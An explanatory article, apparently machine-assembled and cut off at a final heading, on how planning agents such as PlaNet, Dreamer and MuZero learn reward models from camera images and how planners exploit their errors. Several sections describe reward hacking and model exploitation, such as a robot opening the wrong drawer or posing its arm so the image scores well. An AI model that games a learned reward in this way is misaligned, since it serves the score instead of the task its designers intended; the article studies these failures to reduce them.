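# Reward models learned from images and how planning agents exploit them

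## Background: agents that plan against a learned score

A planning agent predicts the result of each course of action and chooses the one whose predicted result scores best. When the agent sees through a camera, engineers can rarely write the prediction or the score by hand, so they train a neural network for each. The dynamics model predicts the next situation from the present one and an action. The reward model takes an image, a video clip or a compressed description of either, and computes a number for how good that input is for the task. Neither network is exact, so a plan can score well because it works or because one of the networks is wrong about it. Much of the research on these agents is about how often such errors produce high scores and what can be done about them.

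### The drawer task

Suppose a robot arm faces a cabinet with three drawers, a fixed camera films them, and a person tells the robot to open the middle drawer. Ten times a second, the robot receives an *observation*, which is one camera image, and sends out an *action*, which is a small movement of the gripper and a command to open or close its fingers. The *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including how far out each drawer is, how fast the arm is moving, and whether the fingers are gripping the handle.

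The robot never receives the state. From the front, a drawer open by a centimetre can look just like a closed one, and the arm may hide the handle. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, calls this perceptual aliasing. A single image fits many states, and each may call for a different action. The usual formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which actions change a hidden state and the agent sees only observations that depend on it. To compensate, agents keep a summary of earlier images and actions.

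A *policy* is a rule that turns what the agent has seen so far into an action. Each time step carries a reward, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a *discount* factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount makes early success worth more than late success. If the robot earns a single reward of 1 when the drawer opens, and γ is 0.99, then opening it after 15 steps is worth 0.86 and opening it after 17 steps is worth 0.84. A smaller γ shortens the agent's effective horizon, which is roughly two seconds when γ is 0.95 and each step lasts a tenth of a second.

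### Why the reward comes from images

A simulator tracks the position of a drawer, so it can easily compute a reward for opening it. DrawerWorld, a simulated benchmark from *Unsupervised Visual Attention and Invariance for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), computes its reward from the positions of the gripper, the object and the goal. A robot in a real kitchen doesn't have those coordinates, and none of its sensors directly detects that the middle drawer is open. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists the usual ways to provide a reward in the real world: build a complete vision system that detects the objects, write task-specific rules that compute a reward from pixels, or fit instruments to every environment. A door-opening experiment described in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) relied on instruments,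 using an inertial sensor to measure the angle of the door and its handle.

A sensor on a door provides a reward only for tasks involving that door. If the same robot should also fill a kettle, someone has to build another sensor or write another rule. *RoboReward* (Lee, 2026) says that real-world robotics has to choose between labour-intensive human labelling and brittle handcrafted objectives, and trains a general reward model on robot data to avoid both. Such a model needs only the camera that the robot already has.

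The network's output is still an estimate of the *true reward*, the quantity the designers want increased. In this case, the true reward is whether the middle drawer is open. Experimenters measure it from the simulator's state or through a human judge, and keep that measurement from the agent. When they do let a robot learn from a direct measurement, they do so for comparison. For example, *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* (2016) compares a robot that learns to open a door from a reward based on demonstration videos with one that learns from an inertial sensor on the door.

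### One decision, step by step

The robot's gripper is in front of the cabinet, and the robot has to choose its next movement. An encoder first compresses the recent images and actions into a *latent state*, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers. The planner then samples many candidate action sequences, each *H* steps long. For each candidate, the dynamics model predicts the latent state after the first action, then uses that prediction and the second action to predict the next state, and so on to the end of the sequence. The reward model scores each predicted state, and the planner adds up the scores. The robot carries out the beginning of the sequence with the highest total, then repeats the whole computation with a new camera image. An encoder and a dynamics model, often with a reward model, make up a *world model*.

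In symbols, with $e$ for the encoder, $f$ for the dynamics model and $\hat r$ for the reward model, the planner looks for

$$a^{*}_{t:t+H-1} = \arg\max_{a_{t:t+H-1}} \; \sum_{k=1}^{H} \gamma^{k-1}\, \hat r(\hat z_{t+k}), \qquad \hat z_t = e(o_{\le t}, a_{<t}), \quad \hat z_{t+k} = f(\hat z_{t+k-1}, a_{t+k-1}).$$

Only the first latent state is computed from real images. The model predicts each later state from the one before it, and the true reward does not appear in the expression.

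Some systems set γ to 1 in the sum because the horizon is short. Others add an estimate of the return beyond step *H*, so that a plan which ends with the fingers around the handle gets credit for the opening that should follow. Still others have no separate reward network and measure the distance between the last predicted latent state and the latent state of a goal image, such as a photograph of the open drawer. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (Fu and Ning, 2026) writes this as a cost to minimise, equal to half the squared distance between the two vectors. The search procedures are the same, with the sign reversed.

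In *model predictive control*, or MPC, an agent plans several steps, executes only the first and then plans again. PlaNet, the first widely used agent to plan from pixels with a learned reward predictor, replans at every step, while Fu and Ning have their agents execute a sequence of 25 movements before they plan again. The actions within a plan are fixed in advance, which can make the planner choose a worse option even when the models are perfect. Murphy gives the example of a safe option worth 20 and a risky one that leads, with equal chances, to one of two places, where going up earns 30 in the first and down earns 30 in the second. A fixed sequence has to commit to up or down beforehand and expects 15 from the risky option, so the planner takes the 20. An agent whose plan could depend on where it landed after the first step would take the risky option and get 30.

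### How planners search

In *random shooting*, the simplest procedure, the planner draws action sequences at random, scores them all and picks the one with the highest score. Few random sequences bring a gripper to a handle, so the planner needs very many draws when the action has many dimensions.

The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) searches for a good action sequence in rounds. Each round draws sequences from a normal distribution, keeps the best-scoring ones, and moves the distribution's mean and spread to match them. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) uses CEM in its agent, PlaNet, with ten rounds that each draw 1,000 sequences of 12 actions and keep the top 100. The planner therefore predicts 120,000 rewards to choose a single movement. It returns the final mean, a sequence it may never have scored. If half of the surviving plans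 reach for the handle from the left and half from the right, their mean may do neither.

*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) discards nothing. It averages all the sampled sequences and gives each a weight that grows exponentially with its score $J_k$:

$$w_k = \frac{\exp(J_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(J_j/\tau)}, \qquad \mu_{\text{new}} = \sum_k w_k\, a^{(k)}.$$

The smaller the temperature τ, the more the best samples dominate the average. *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (2017) connects the method to path integral control, a theory that expresses the best control as an expectation over all possible trajectories. The planner often starts from its previous plan, shifted forward by one step. *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2019) combines the weighted average with a filter that correlates neighbouring actions, which makes the candidates smoother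 and the search space smaller.

*Gradient-based planning* relies on the networks being differentiable. The planner starts from one action sequence, computes how the total score would change with each action, and adjusts every action slightly in the direction that raises the score, often repeating this for about a hundred steps. It needs fewer candidates but requires backward passes as well as forward ones. In its comparisons, *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) allots CEM and MPPI 9,000 forward predictions of whole sequences per decision, and the gradient method 3,000 forward and 3,000 backward passes.

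*Tree search* builds plans one action at a time, so sequences that begin the same way share computation. A complete tree grows exponentially with depth. Monte Carlo tree search therefore concentrates on branches that have scored well or have seldom been tried, estimates the value of each new leaf, and passes the estimate back up to the root. The game-playing program MuZero does this with a learned latent dynamics model and learned predictions of reward and value. Tree search suits a short list of discrete moves, but *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) applies tree-growing methods from robot motion planning in the latent space of a world model, where the actions are continuous.

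### Planning, imagination and direct training

All these procedures run at decision time, while the robot waits. The same two networks can also be used beforehand to train a policy. In *training in imagination*, the policy acts inside the world model, the reward model scores the predicted results, and a learning algorithm changes the policy to raise the scores. The trained policy then picks each action in a single pass, without search. Murphy calls this kind of training background planning and points out that Dreamer, a family of agents that train this way, grew out of PlaNet, which searched at every step. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey*, treat decision-time planning and training in imagination as alternative uses of one learned dynamics model and one learned reward model. Video generators that respond to actions can replace the dynamics model, and training a policy inside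 one is also training in imagination.

A third arrangement has no learned dynamics model. The policy acts in the real world or in a conventional physics simulator, and the reward model scores the images the camera actually takes. *Look Ma, No Hands! Agent-Environment Factorization of Egocentric Videos* (2023) contains a small case close to the running example. A real robot stands at a fixed distance from a drawer and chooses only how far to reach before it closes its hand and pulls back. A learned reward function scores one camera image at the attempted grasp and another after the arm retracts, and the trial's reward is the sum of the two scores. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) similarly trains policies for several manipulation skills on real robots, from images alone.

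A decision-time planner optimises afresh for every situation, and the number of candidates and rounds indicates how much it optimises. A policy is optimised over the whole of training, so once it has learned to exploit an error in the score, it does so again wherever the situation looks similar.

### Where error enters

If the planner predicts that a sequence of actions will open the middle drawer, but the drawer stays shut when the robot executes the sequence, there are three places to look for the fault.

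The images may not show whether the drawer is open. If the gripper blocks the view of the drawer front, the images are the same either way, and no reward model can score both cases correctly. An encoder that discards a small visible gap has the same effect. The dynamics model may have wrongly predicted, for example, that the drawer would move with the gripper when in reality the fingers slip off the handle. Or the reward model may have wrongly given a high score to an image that clearly shows the top drawer open.

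A line of algebra separates the three. Write $\hat z$ for the predicted latent state, $z$ for the one the encoder computes from the real images after execution, $s$ for the real state, $R(s)$ for the true reward, and $\bar R(z)$ for the average true reward over all the states that could lie behind $z$. Then

$$\hat r(\hat z) - R(s) = \underbrace{\hat r(\hat z) - \hat r(z)}_{\text{dynamics model}} + \underbrace{\hat r(z) - \bar R(z)}_{\text{reward model}} + \underbrace{\bar R(z) - R(s)}_{\text{camera and encoder}}.$$

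The split is not entirely clean. A mispredicted latent state may be unlike any that a real image would produce, in which case some of the error counted in the first term comes from the reward model. The average in the last term also depends on how often each hidden state occurs, and an agent that learns to hold its arm in front of the drawer changes those frequencies.

In *model exploitation*, a plan gains predicted reward through the first term by relying on an event that the dynamics model predicts but that does not happen in the world. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) calls a plan adversarial if it succeeds in the model's prediction but fails when the robot carries it out. The name comes from adversarial images, which are optimised until a classifier misidentifies them.

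*Reward hacking* means gaining learned reward through behaviour that does not achieve the task, and it works through the other two terms. The robot opens the top drawer, or leaves its arm where the image looks right, and the reward model scores the real result highly. The name also applies to hacking hand-written rewards. Murphy describes a soccer-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

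An experimenter can often tell the two failures apart by running the reward model on images taken after execution. If the score drops sharply, the prediction was wrong. If it stays high even though the drawer is closed, the problem is in the reward model or the camera view. Replanning helps more with wrong predictions, because a new image replaces the predicted scene with the actual one. A reward model that scores the actual scene incorrectly will keep doing so at every step.

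*Overoptimisation* means optimising the learned score past the point where the true reward levels off or begins to fall, whether through more CEM rounds, more gradient steps or more policy training. The term describes the course of the search and can involve any of the three errors. Because the learned score may keep rising throughout, an experimenter has to plot both it and the true reward against the amount of optimisation to detect the problem.

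## Predicting reward from a latent state inside a world model

A reward model is easiest to train when the environment supplies the rewards. A simulator can record a reward with every camera image, and a network can learn to predict the reward from the image. In a world model, this network is usually a small *reward head* that predicts the reward from the latent state instead. Tasks without recorded rewards need other training targets, such as estimates of progress.

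### From image to reward in PlaNet

PlaNet's camera image has 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, which makes 12,288 numbers. Its world model, which Hafner and colleagues call a *recurrent state-space model*, turns each image into a latent state with two parts. The deterministic part, $h_t$, consists of 200 numbers from a recurrent network and carries the memory of earlier steps. The stochastic part, $u_t$, consists of 30 numbers drawn from a normal distribution. It leaves room for events that the memory cannot settle, such as whether the fingers caught the handle. One time step runs as follows:

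$$
\begin{aligned}
h_t &= g(h_{t-1}, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) && \text{update the memory}\\
\hat u_t &\sim p(u_t \mid h_t) && \text{predict without the image}\\
u_t &\sim q(u_t \mid h_t, o_t) && \text{correct with the image}\\
\hat r_t &= \hat r(h_t, u_t) && \text{predict the reward}
\end{aligned}
$$

Once the new image arrives, a convolutional encoder computes the distribution $q$, and a sample from $q$ replaces the prediction $\hat u_t$. The reward head has two layers of 200 units and computes one number from $h_t$ and $u_t$, which together contain 230 numbers. A decoder reconstructs the entire image from the same 230 numbers.

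PlaNet trains all these networks together on 50-step pieces of past episodes. Leaving out constants, the loss is

$$
\mathcal L = \sum_t \Big[\; \underbrace{\tfrac12 \lVert o_t - \hat o_t\rVert^2}_{\text{image}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12 (r_t - \hat r_t)^2}_{\text{reward}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(u_t\mid h_t,o_t)\,\Vert\, p(u_t\mid h_t)\big)}_{\text{prediction against correction}} \Big].
$$

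Both squared errors come from likelihoods. If the model treats the reward as normally distributed around its prediction with variance 1, the negative log-likelihood of the recorded reward is half the squared error plus a constant. The same holds for each pixel value.

The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the image-corrected distribution lies from the one predicted before the image was used. Minimizing it pulls the prediction toward the corrected distribution and discourages the encoder from storing details that could not have been predicted from the memory. PlaNet ignores the term when it falls below a small threshold, so the encoder can always pass on some new information.

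### Rewards for states that no image has corrected

In training, the reward head receives only values of $u_t$ that have been corrected using an image. During a search there are no new images, so PlaNet feeds each uncorrected draw $\hat u$ back into the memory, and the reward head scores predicted states for all 12 steps of a plan. PlaNet repeats each action for two to eight simulator steps, depending on the task, so the last of these states lies 24 to 96 simulator steps beyond the last real image. The planner never runs the decoder, which makes the search fast.

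The KL term makes this substitution reasonable. It pulls each one-step prediction towards the distribution that the image would have produced, so a predicted state should resemble the head's training inputs. However, it does not train chains of predictions. Hafner and colleagues tried to fix this with *latent overshooting*, which applies the same penalty to predictions several steps ahead. It helped some other models but slightly lowered the scores of the recurrent state-space model, and the final agent does not use it. If the model wrongly predicts at the fourth step that the drawer moves with the gripper, the remaining eight latent states describe an open drawer, and the head predicts a high reward for all of them.

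PlaNet's scores show how much such errors lower performance. The researchers ran the same CEM search with the true simulator in place of both learned networks on six simulated control tasks, each with a maximum score of 1,000. The largest loss was about 15 per cent, at spinning an object with a finger, where PlaNet scored 700 against 825 with the simulator. It scored 951 against 994 at walking and 662 against 656 at running as a cheetah.

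Two features of PlaNet's design probably helped. First, it regularly runs its planner in the environment and adds the episode to its training data, so a plan that relied on a false prediction soon becomes a training example that contradicts that prediction. Second, its latent state includes a random draw. A version with a purely deterministic latent state did not learn the tasks. Hafner and colleagues suggest that the planner can easily exploit such a model, and that the noise may add a safety margin to the plans.

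### The 2020 comparison of five designs

The planner never uses the decoder, so a simpler model could predict only rewards. Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* by running five predictive models under the same CEM planner on seven control tasks. One model predicted only rewards. The other four also predicted images, but differed in whether the dynamics ran on pixels or latent states and whether the reward head read a predicted image or a latent state.

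In the online setting, each model gathered its own training data over 1,000 episodes. In the offline setting, all five trained on the same pool of data from the online runs. The table averages the published scores over the seven tasks.

| Dynamics run on | Reward head reads | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| no image prediction | recurrent state | 237 | 477 |
| pixels | predicted image | 387 | 682 |
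| pixels | latent state | 367 | 677 |
| latent states (PlaNet) | latent state | 527 | 625 |
| latent states | predicted image | 409 | 506 |
| true simulator | true reward | 598 | – |

The offline scores are the 90th percentile of 100 episodes and the online scores are averages, so the two columns cannot be compared. Within each column, the reward-only model scores lowest. It had only 82,000 parameters against PlaNet's 5.5 million, but size does not explain the gap, because PlaNet without its image loss did no better overall than the small model. When PlaNet had to predict only part of each image, its scores rose with the size of that part.

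Offline, designs with lower reward error mostly scored higher, with a correlation of −0.98 between error and score on the cheetah task. Online, Babaeizadeh and colleagues shrank two of the models step by step to make them less accurate. The correlation then ranged from −0.85 to +0.94 depending on the task, so on some tasks the agents with worse reward predictions did better. Each of these online correlations comes from only a few model sizes, but noise alone is unlikely to explain the sign changes. They speculate that an overly optimistic model leads the planner to unfamiliar states, and that data from these states improves the next round of training.

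That explanation assumes the agent keeps collecting data. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset never tries out its optimistic predictions during training, so nothing corrects them. A further test is consistent with this. The researchers trained the models on low-reward cheetah data and tested their reward predictions on high-reward states. The two best offline designs predicted rewards that were too low. The design that combined latent dynamics with a reward head on predicted images extrapolated well to higher rewards, but it had been one of the weakest offline, and the researchers attribute that weakness to excessive optimism.

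The absolute scores are low for their time. To keep the computation manageable for the slower models, Babaeizadeh and colleagues gave the planner 128 candidates per round instead of PlaNet's 1,000 and trained on 12-step sequences instead of 50-step ones. PlaNet scored 426 on the cheetah task in their study and 662 in its own paper.

### What the latent state keeps

Predicting images helped in 2020, but the image loss also determines what the latent state contains. Each image contributes thousands of squared errors to the loss, while the reward contributes only one. In *HarmonyDream*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that the reward loss was about a hundredth of the image loss in DreamerV2, a successor of PlaNet that trains a policy in imagination.

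In one example, a robot arm had to pull up a lever. The world model wrongly predicted that the lever moved with the arm, and its reward predictions were wrong too. A model trained with a hundred times the weight on the reward loss made neither mistake on the same trajectory. On three manipulation tasks, raising the weight to 10 or 100 made the agents learn much faster. Removing the image loss gave worse and more erratic results, which agrees with the 2020 comparison. HarmonyDream adjusts the weights during training to keep the loss terms at a similar size, and it raised scores on visual robotic tasks by 10 to 69 percentage points.

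A latent state trained by reconstruction keeps whatever covers many pixels and may lose small objects, however important they are. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) shows this for DreamerV3 in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, where some reconstructions lack diamonds and the arrows that skeletons shoot. The examples are the five worst out of 1,024, so they do not show how often this happens. The paper's own model, EMERALD, preserves such details by replacing the single latent vector with a four-by-four grid of latent codes. It was the first agent to beat human experts at Crafter within ten million steps.

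Distracting backgrounds make the problem worse. In *MuDreamer*, Burchi and Timofte (2024) put videos of driving cars behind the simulated bodies in 20 control tasks. DreamerV3's mean score fell from 740 to 84, compared with 48 for random actions. Its reconstructions showed the traffic but not the body the agent was supposed to control.

MuDreamer avoids this by preventing the decoder from influencing the latent state. It trains the latent state to predict the value (the expected return from that point on) and the action that led from the previous image to the current one, instead of using the image loss. Its average score was 785 with plain backgrounds and 517 with the videos, and its reconstructions showed the body against a blurred background.

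Rewards alone again provided too little signal. Without the value and action predictions, MuDreamer's mean score on plain backgrounds dropped to 505. It also needs batch normalisation, which rescales the network's activations, because otherwise the latent state can collapse to a constant on some tasks. With video backgrounds, MuDreamer still scored almost nothing on several hard tasks, including one with sparse rewards that it had partly solved on a plain background.

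An ablation of DreamerV3 seems to conflict with MuDreamer's results. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) blocked either the image loss or the reward and value losses from shaping the latent state, and tested both versions on 14 tasks. Performance depended mostly on the image loss. But they removed the image loss without replacing it, whereas MuDreamer adds action prediction and changes the normalisation. Together, the experiments suggest that a latent state needs some dense training signal besides reward, and that images are a convenient but wasteful one.

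MuZero takes the value-centred approach furthest. Burchi and Timofte's MuDreamer paper describes MuZero's model as running forward several steps from one observation and learning at every step to match the reward, the value and the move that tree search ranks highest. The reward head therefore trains on predicted latent states, the same kind it later scores during search. This loss does not require the latent state to keep details that don't help with those three predictions. If no robot in the training data opened the top drawer, the latent state need not distinguish the top drawer from the middle one.

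TD-MPC also avoids image reconstruction, but it searches over continuous actions. Its planner adds the rewards predicted over a few steps to a learned estimate of the value beyond them. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) reports that TD-MPC learns this value from the rewards it actually received, while DreamerV3 learns its values only from the reward head's output. An error in the head therefore affects only the planned steps in TD-MPC, but in DreamerV3 it affects the whole policy through the value estimate. TD-MPC2 also plans with predicted rewards and learns values from received ones.

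In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) train their agent, Dreamer 4, in separate stages. They first train it to compress and reconstruct video, then freeze the encoder. Next, they train a transformer on the dynamics of the compressed frames. They add a reward head after that and fine-tune the transformer with it. The reward loss can change what the transformer extracts from the frames but not what the encoder stores, so any detail the encoder dropped is permanently lost. The encoder compensates by being far larger than PlaNet's and spreading each frame over 256 spatial tokens.

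Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without acting in the game during training. The reward labels came from game events logged in the recordings. Starting from an imitation policy, the agent improved by training in imagination against the reward head, and the improvement held in the real game. The final agent made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of 1,000 test episodes and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. A penalty kept the policy close to the imitation policy, which limited how far it could exploit errors in the learned reward.

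### Squared error, symlog and two-hot targets

The control tasks that PlaNet solved pay at most 1 per simulator step, and squared error works well on that scale. It works badly when one agent has to handle many environments with the same settings. If the head predicts 0 and the recorded reward is 1,000, the gradient is a thousand times larger than for a reward of 1, and training can diverge. DreamerV3 therefore compresses rewards with the *symlog* function, whose inverse is *symexp*:

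$$
\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1), \qquad \mathrm{symexp}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\big(e^{|x|}-1\big).
$$

Rewards of 1, 10 and 1,000 become 0.69, 2.40 and 6.91. Values near zero hardly change, and negative values keep their sign, whereas an ordinary logarithm is undefined for them.

DreamerV3 also turns the regression into a classification. The head outputs probabilities for 255 bins, spaced evenly from −20 to 20 on the symlog scale. The training target is *two-hot*, meaning it splits a weight of 1 between the two bins on either side of the recorded reward, with more going to the nearer one. The loss is the cross-entropy between the target and the predicted probabilities, so the gradient no longer grows with the size of the reward.

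Suppose that the reward is 10 and that the nearest bins lie at symlog values 2 and 3. On the raw scale these bins stand for 6.39 and 19.09. Interpolating on the raw scale gives the lower bin a weight of (19.09 − 10)/(19.09 − 6.39) = 0.716 and the upper bin 0.284. A head that has learned these probabilities perfectly predicts

$$0.716 \times 6.39 + 0.284 \times 19.09 = 10.$$

On the symlog scale, 10 becomes 2.398, and the weights are 0.602 and 0.398. Averaging the bin positions with these weights gives 2.398, which symexp turns back into 10. But if the weights come from the symlog scale and the average from the raw scale, the result is

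$$0.602 \times 6.39 + 0.398 \times 19.09 \approx 11.4.$$

An implementation that mixes the two conventions would overestimate this reward by 14 per cent even after perfect training. With DreamerV3's actual bins, which are only 0.157 apart, the same mistake would give an estimate of 10.02.

None of the Dreamer versions mixes the raw and symlog scales. DreamerV2, like PlaNet, uses squared error on the raw reward. In the first version of the DreamerV3 paper, Hafner and colleagues describe the reward loss as squared error on the symlog value in one place and as two-hot classification in another. Both descriptions stay on the symlog scale until a final symexp. The later revision moves the bins, the interpolation and the average to the raw scale. Dreamer 4 uses the revised form, while MuDreamer builds its targets in the earlier one.

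The choice of averaging scale matters more when the reward head is uncertain. If a situation leads to a reward of 0 or 100 with equal probability, averaging on the raw scale gives the expected reward, 50. Averaging on the symlog scale gives 2.31, which symexp converts to about 9. An agent choosing between this gamble and a certain reward of 20 would take the 20 under the first version of DreamerV3, which averages on the symlog scale, and the gamble under the revision, which averages on the raw scale.

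DreamerV3 also sets the reward head's initial output weights to zero, because an untrained head with random weights sometimes predicted large rewards, which delayed learning.

### Why sparse rewards are hard to fit

A simulator might give a reward of 1 on the single frame in which the drawer first counts as open, and 0 on every other frame, even though the frames just before and after look almost the same. A reward head that predicts the 1 a frame too late is wrong on two frames and has a total squared error of 2, while one that predicts 0 throughout has a total of only 1. Lee and colleagues argue in *DreamSmooth* that squared error therefore trains reward heads to omit sparse rewards from their predictions.

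When the timing of a reward is uncertain, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error spreads the reward over the possible frames. If a reward of 1 is equally likely to fall on any of five frames, predicting 0.2 on each gives a total squared error of 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.8, compared with 1 for predicting zero throughout. That difference is small in an episode of hundreds of frames, so training only weakly pushes the reward head to learn the event. Two-hot classification does not solve this, because a head that assigns the reward a probability of 0.2 in each of the five frames also predicts an average of 0.2.

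Lee and colleagues found that DreamerV3's reward head missed rewards even though it already uses classification. In Crafter, which gives a reward of 1 the first time a player reaches each of 22 achievements, the head missed most of the rewards. In a simulated sequence of desk tasks, the head did not reliably detect when the second task was complete, and the policy never got past the first task. In an earth-moving task, the head failed to predict the reward for emptying rocks into a truck, and the policy often dropped the rocks beside the truck.

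Rewarded frames are rare, which is part of the trouble. Lee and colleagues drew half of the training sequences from those that contained a sparse reward, which helped on the desk tasks. Dreamer 4 also takes half of its training sequences from recordings in which the player completes a task. Hafner and colleagues train its dynamics model only on the other half, which is sampled uniformly, because a dynamics model trained mostly on successes would predict success too often.

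DreamSmooth changes the reward labels before storing an episode. It spreads each reward over the neighbouring time steps and keeps the sum the same, so a prediction a few frames early or late is penalised only slightly. With these smoothed labels, DreamerV3 predicted rewards more accurately for 15 of the 19 Crafter achievements that the agents ever reached. Its policies improved considerably on the desk tasks, the earth-moving task and turning a block in a robot hand. Smoothing with a bell-shaped window also worked better than oversampling.

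In Crafter, however, the agents with bell-shaped or uniform smoothing scored lower than plain DreamerV3, although their reward heads missed fewer rewards. Both kinds of smoothing move some of the reward to frames before the achievement, so the head has to anticipate it. Lee and colleagues believe that this produced more false positives, meaning rewards predicted for achievements that did not happen. A false positive gives the agent a reason to pursue something other than the task. Smoothing that spreads reward only to later frames avoids this problem, and Lee and colleagues prove that it leaves the best policy unchanged.

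## Learning reward from human judgments, goal images and task videos

The reward heads in PlaNet and Dreamer learn to predict rewards recorded from a simulator or game. A kitchen robot's camera records no rewards, so people have to provide the information another way. They can collect pictures of the finished task, compare short clips of behaviour, photograph the goal, or demonstrate the task on video. Each source produces a different kind of training label and a different typical error. The newest reward models train on very large collections of robot videos and take the task as a written instruction.

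### Pictures of success

The simplest label is a yes or a no. An engineer takes photographs of the kitchen with the middle drawer open and others with it closed, then trains a network to tell them apart. Let $f(o)$ be the network's output for image $o$, and let $\sigma$ be the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With goal images $G$ and negative images $N$, the usual loss is

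$$\mathcal L = -\,\mathbb E_{o\in G}\big[\log \sigma(f(o))\big] - \mathbb E_{o\in N}\big[\log(1-\sigma(f(o)))\big].$$

The predicted probability of success, or its logarithm, then serves as the reward.

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduces VICE, a method that learns from labels of this kind. It is designed for tasks where people can supply examples of the desired result but no full demonstrations, with a focus on images. The agent tries to maximise the probability that an event happens at some point, instead of a sum of rewards. VICE takes its negative examples from the policy's own experience and keeps updating the reward while the policy learns.

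The choice of negatives largely determines the errors. A classifier trained once on a fixed set can use any difference between the two piles of photographs. If the arm was out of view in every goal picture, a closed drawer with no arm in front of it may score well. Fresh negatives from the policy correct such a shortcut soon after the policy starts to use it, but they have a drawback of their own. If an image occurs with density $p(o)$ among the goal images and $q(o)$ among the negatives, the output with the lowest loss is

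$$\sigma(f(o)) = \frac{p(o)}{p(o)+q(o)}.$$

The classifier should give a score of 1 to a goal image that the policy never produces. Once the policy produces images of open drawers in the same proportions as the goal photographs, the same images should get only ½, because real successes are now being added to the training set as negatives. The score therefore depends on how the policy behaved when the classifier was last trained.

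A yes-or-no label also offers little guidance before the first success. In simulation, Lee trained a network to predict either success or progress from videos of three manipulation tasks, then used its predictions as the reward for training policies. Policies trained on predicted progress learned almost as fast as those trained on the simulator's true success signal, while those trained on predicted success did clearly worse. Measuring progress as a continuous number or as one of five levels gave similar results.

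### Comparisons between clips

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to score either one. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and marks one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. A follow-up on video games, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), uses clips of 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. Its reward model is a convolutional network that scores one observation at a time and does not take the agent's actions as input.

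The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for deriving scores from pairwise contests, connects these judgments to a reward. It treats the probability that a person prefers a clip as growing exponentially with the clip's summed reward. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the sums of $\hat r(o_t)$ over the two clips, then

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \sigma(R_1-R_2), \qquad \mathcal L = -\mu_1 \log P(1\succ 2) - \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1).$$

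The label $(\mu_1,\mu_2)$ is (1, 0) if the person prefers the first clip, (0, 1) if the second, and (½, ½) for a tie. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) uses the same loss for a reward that depends on both the state and the action.

Suppose the model's rewards add up to 3 for a clip in which the drawer moves and to 2 for a clip in which the fingers slip. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is σ(1) = 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person prefers the first clip and 1.31 if they prefer the second. Even when the prediction is correct, training raises the reward of every frame in the preferred clip and lowers the reward of every frame in the other, with a gradient of size 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 for each frame.

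The label covers the whole clip, so the loss pushes the predicted reward for every frame equally. Moving reward between the 25 frames doesn't change the loss if the sum stays the same, so the network needs many different clips to learn whether to reward the moving drawer or the nearby gripper. Rewarding the wrong one is the typical error. The loss also ignores timing within a clip, because the sum has no discount.

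Comparisons also don't determine the reward's zero point or scale. Adding a constant to every frame's reward doesn't change the predicted preference between clips of equal length. If people always agree about a pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows. Policy training is very sensitive to the size of the reward, so *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* rescales it every 100,000 steps to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05.

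### Distance to a goal image

Planners that measure the distance to a goal photograph need no reward training. *DINO-WM* (2024) encodes images with DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on unlabelled photographs, and trains only a dynamics model on the resulting features. Its decision-time planner minimises the squared distance to the features of the goal image $o_g$:

$$C = \lVert \hat z_{t+H} - e(o_g) \rVert^2 .$$

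The goal image replaces the label, and the only loss is the dynamics model's prediction error. The user changes the task by changing the goal image. *DINO-WM* includes plans from the same starting image to different goals, in a maze and in a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block.

The distance counts everything in the picture, whether or not it matters to the task. DINOv2 divides an image into a grid of patches and computes a feature vector for each. Suppose that the arm covers 20 patches, that opening the drawer changes 6, and that every patch that differs from the goal picture adds 1 to the distance. A plan that matches the arm's pose but leaves the drawer closed ends at a distance of 6. A plan that opens the drawer but leaves the arm somewhere else ends at 40, because 20 patches lack the arm and 20 others contain it. The planner picks the smaller distance and leaves the drawer closed.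 Pretrained features make the distance less sensitive to small changes in pixels, but they don't indicate which object matters to the user.

### Telling demonstrations from the robot's own attempts

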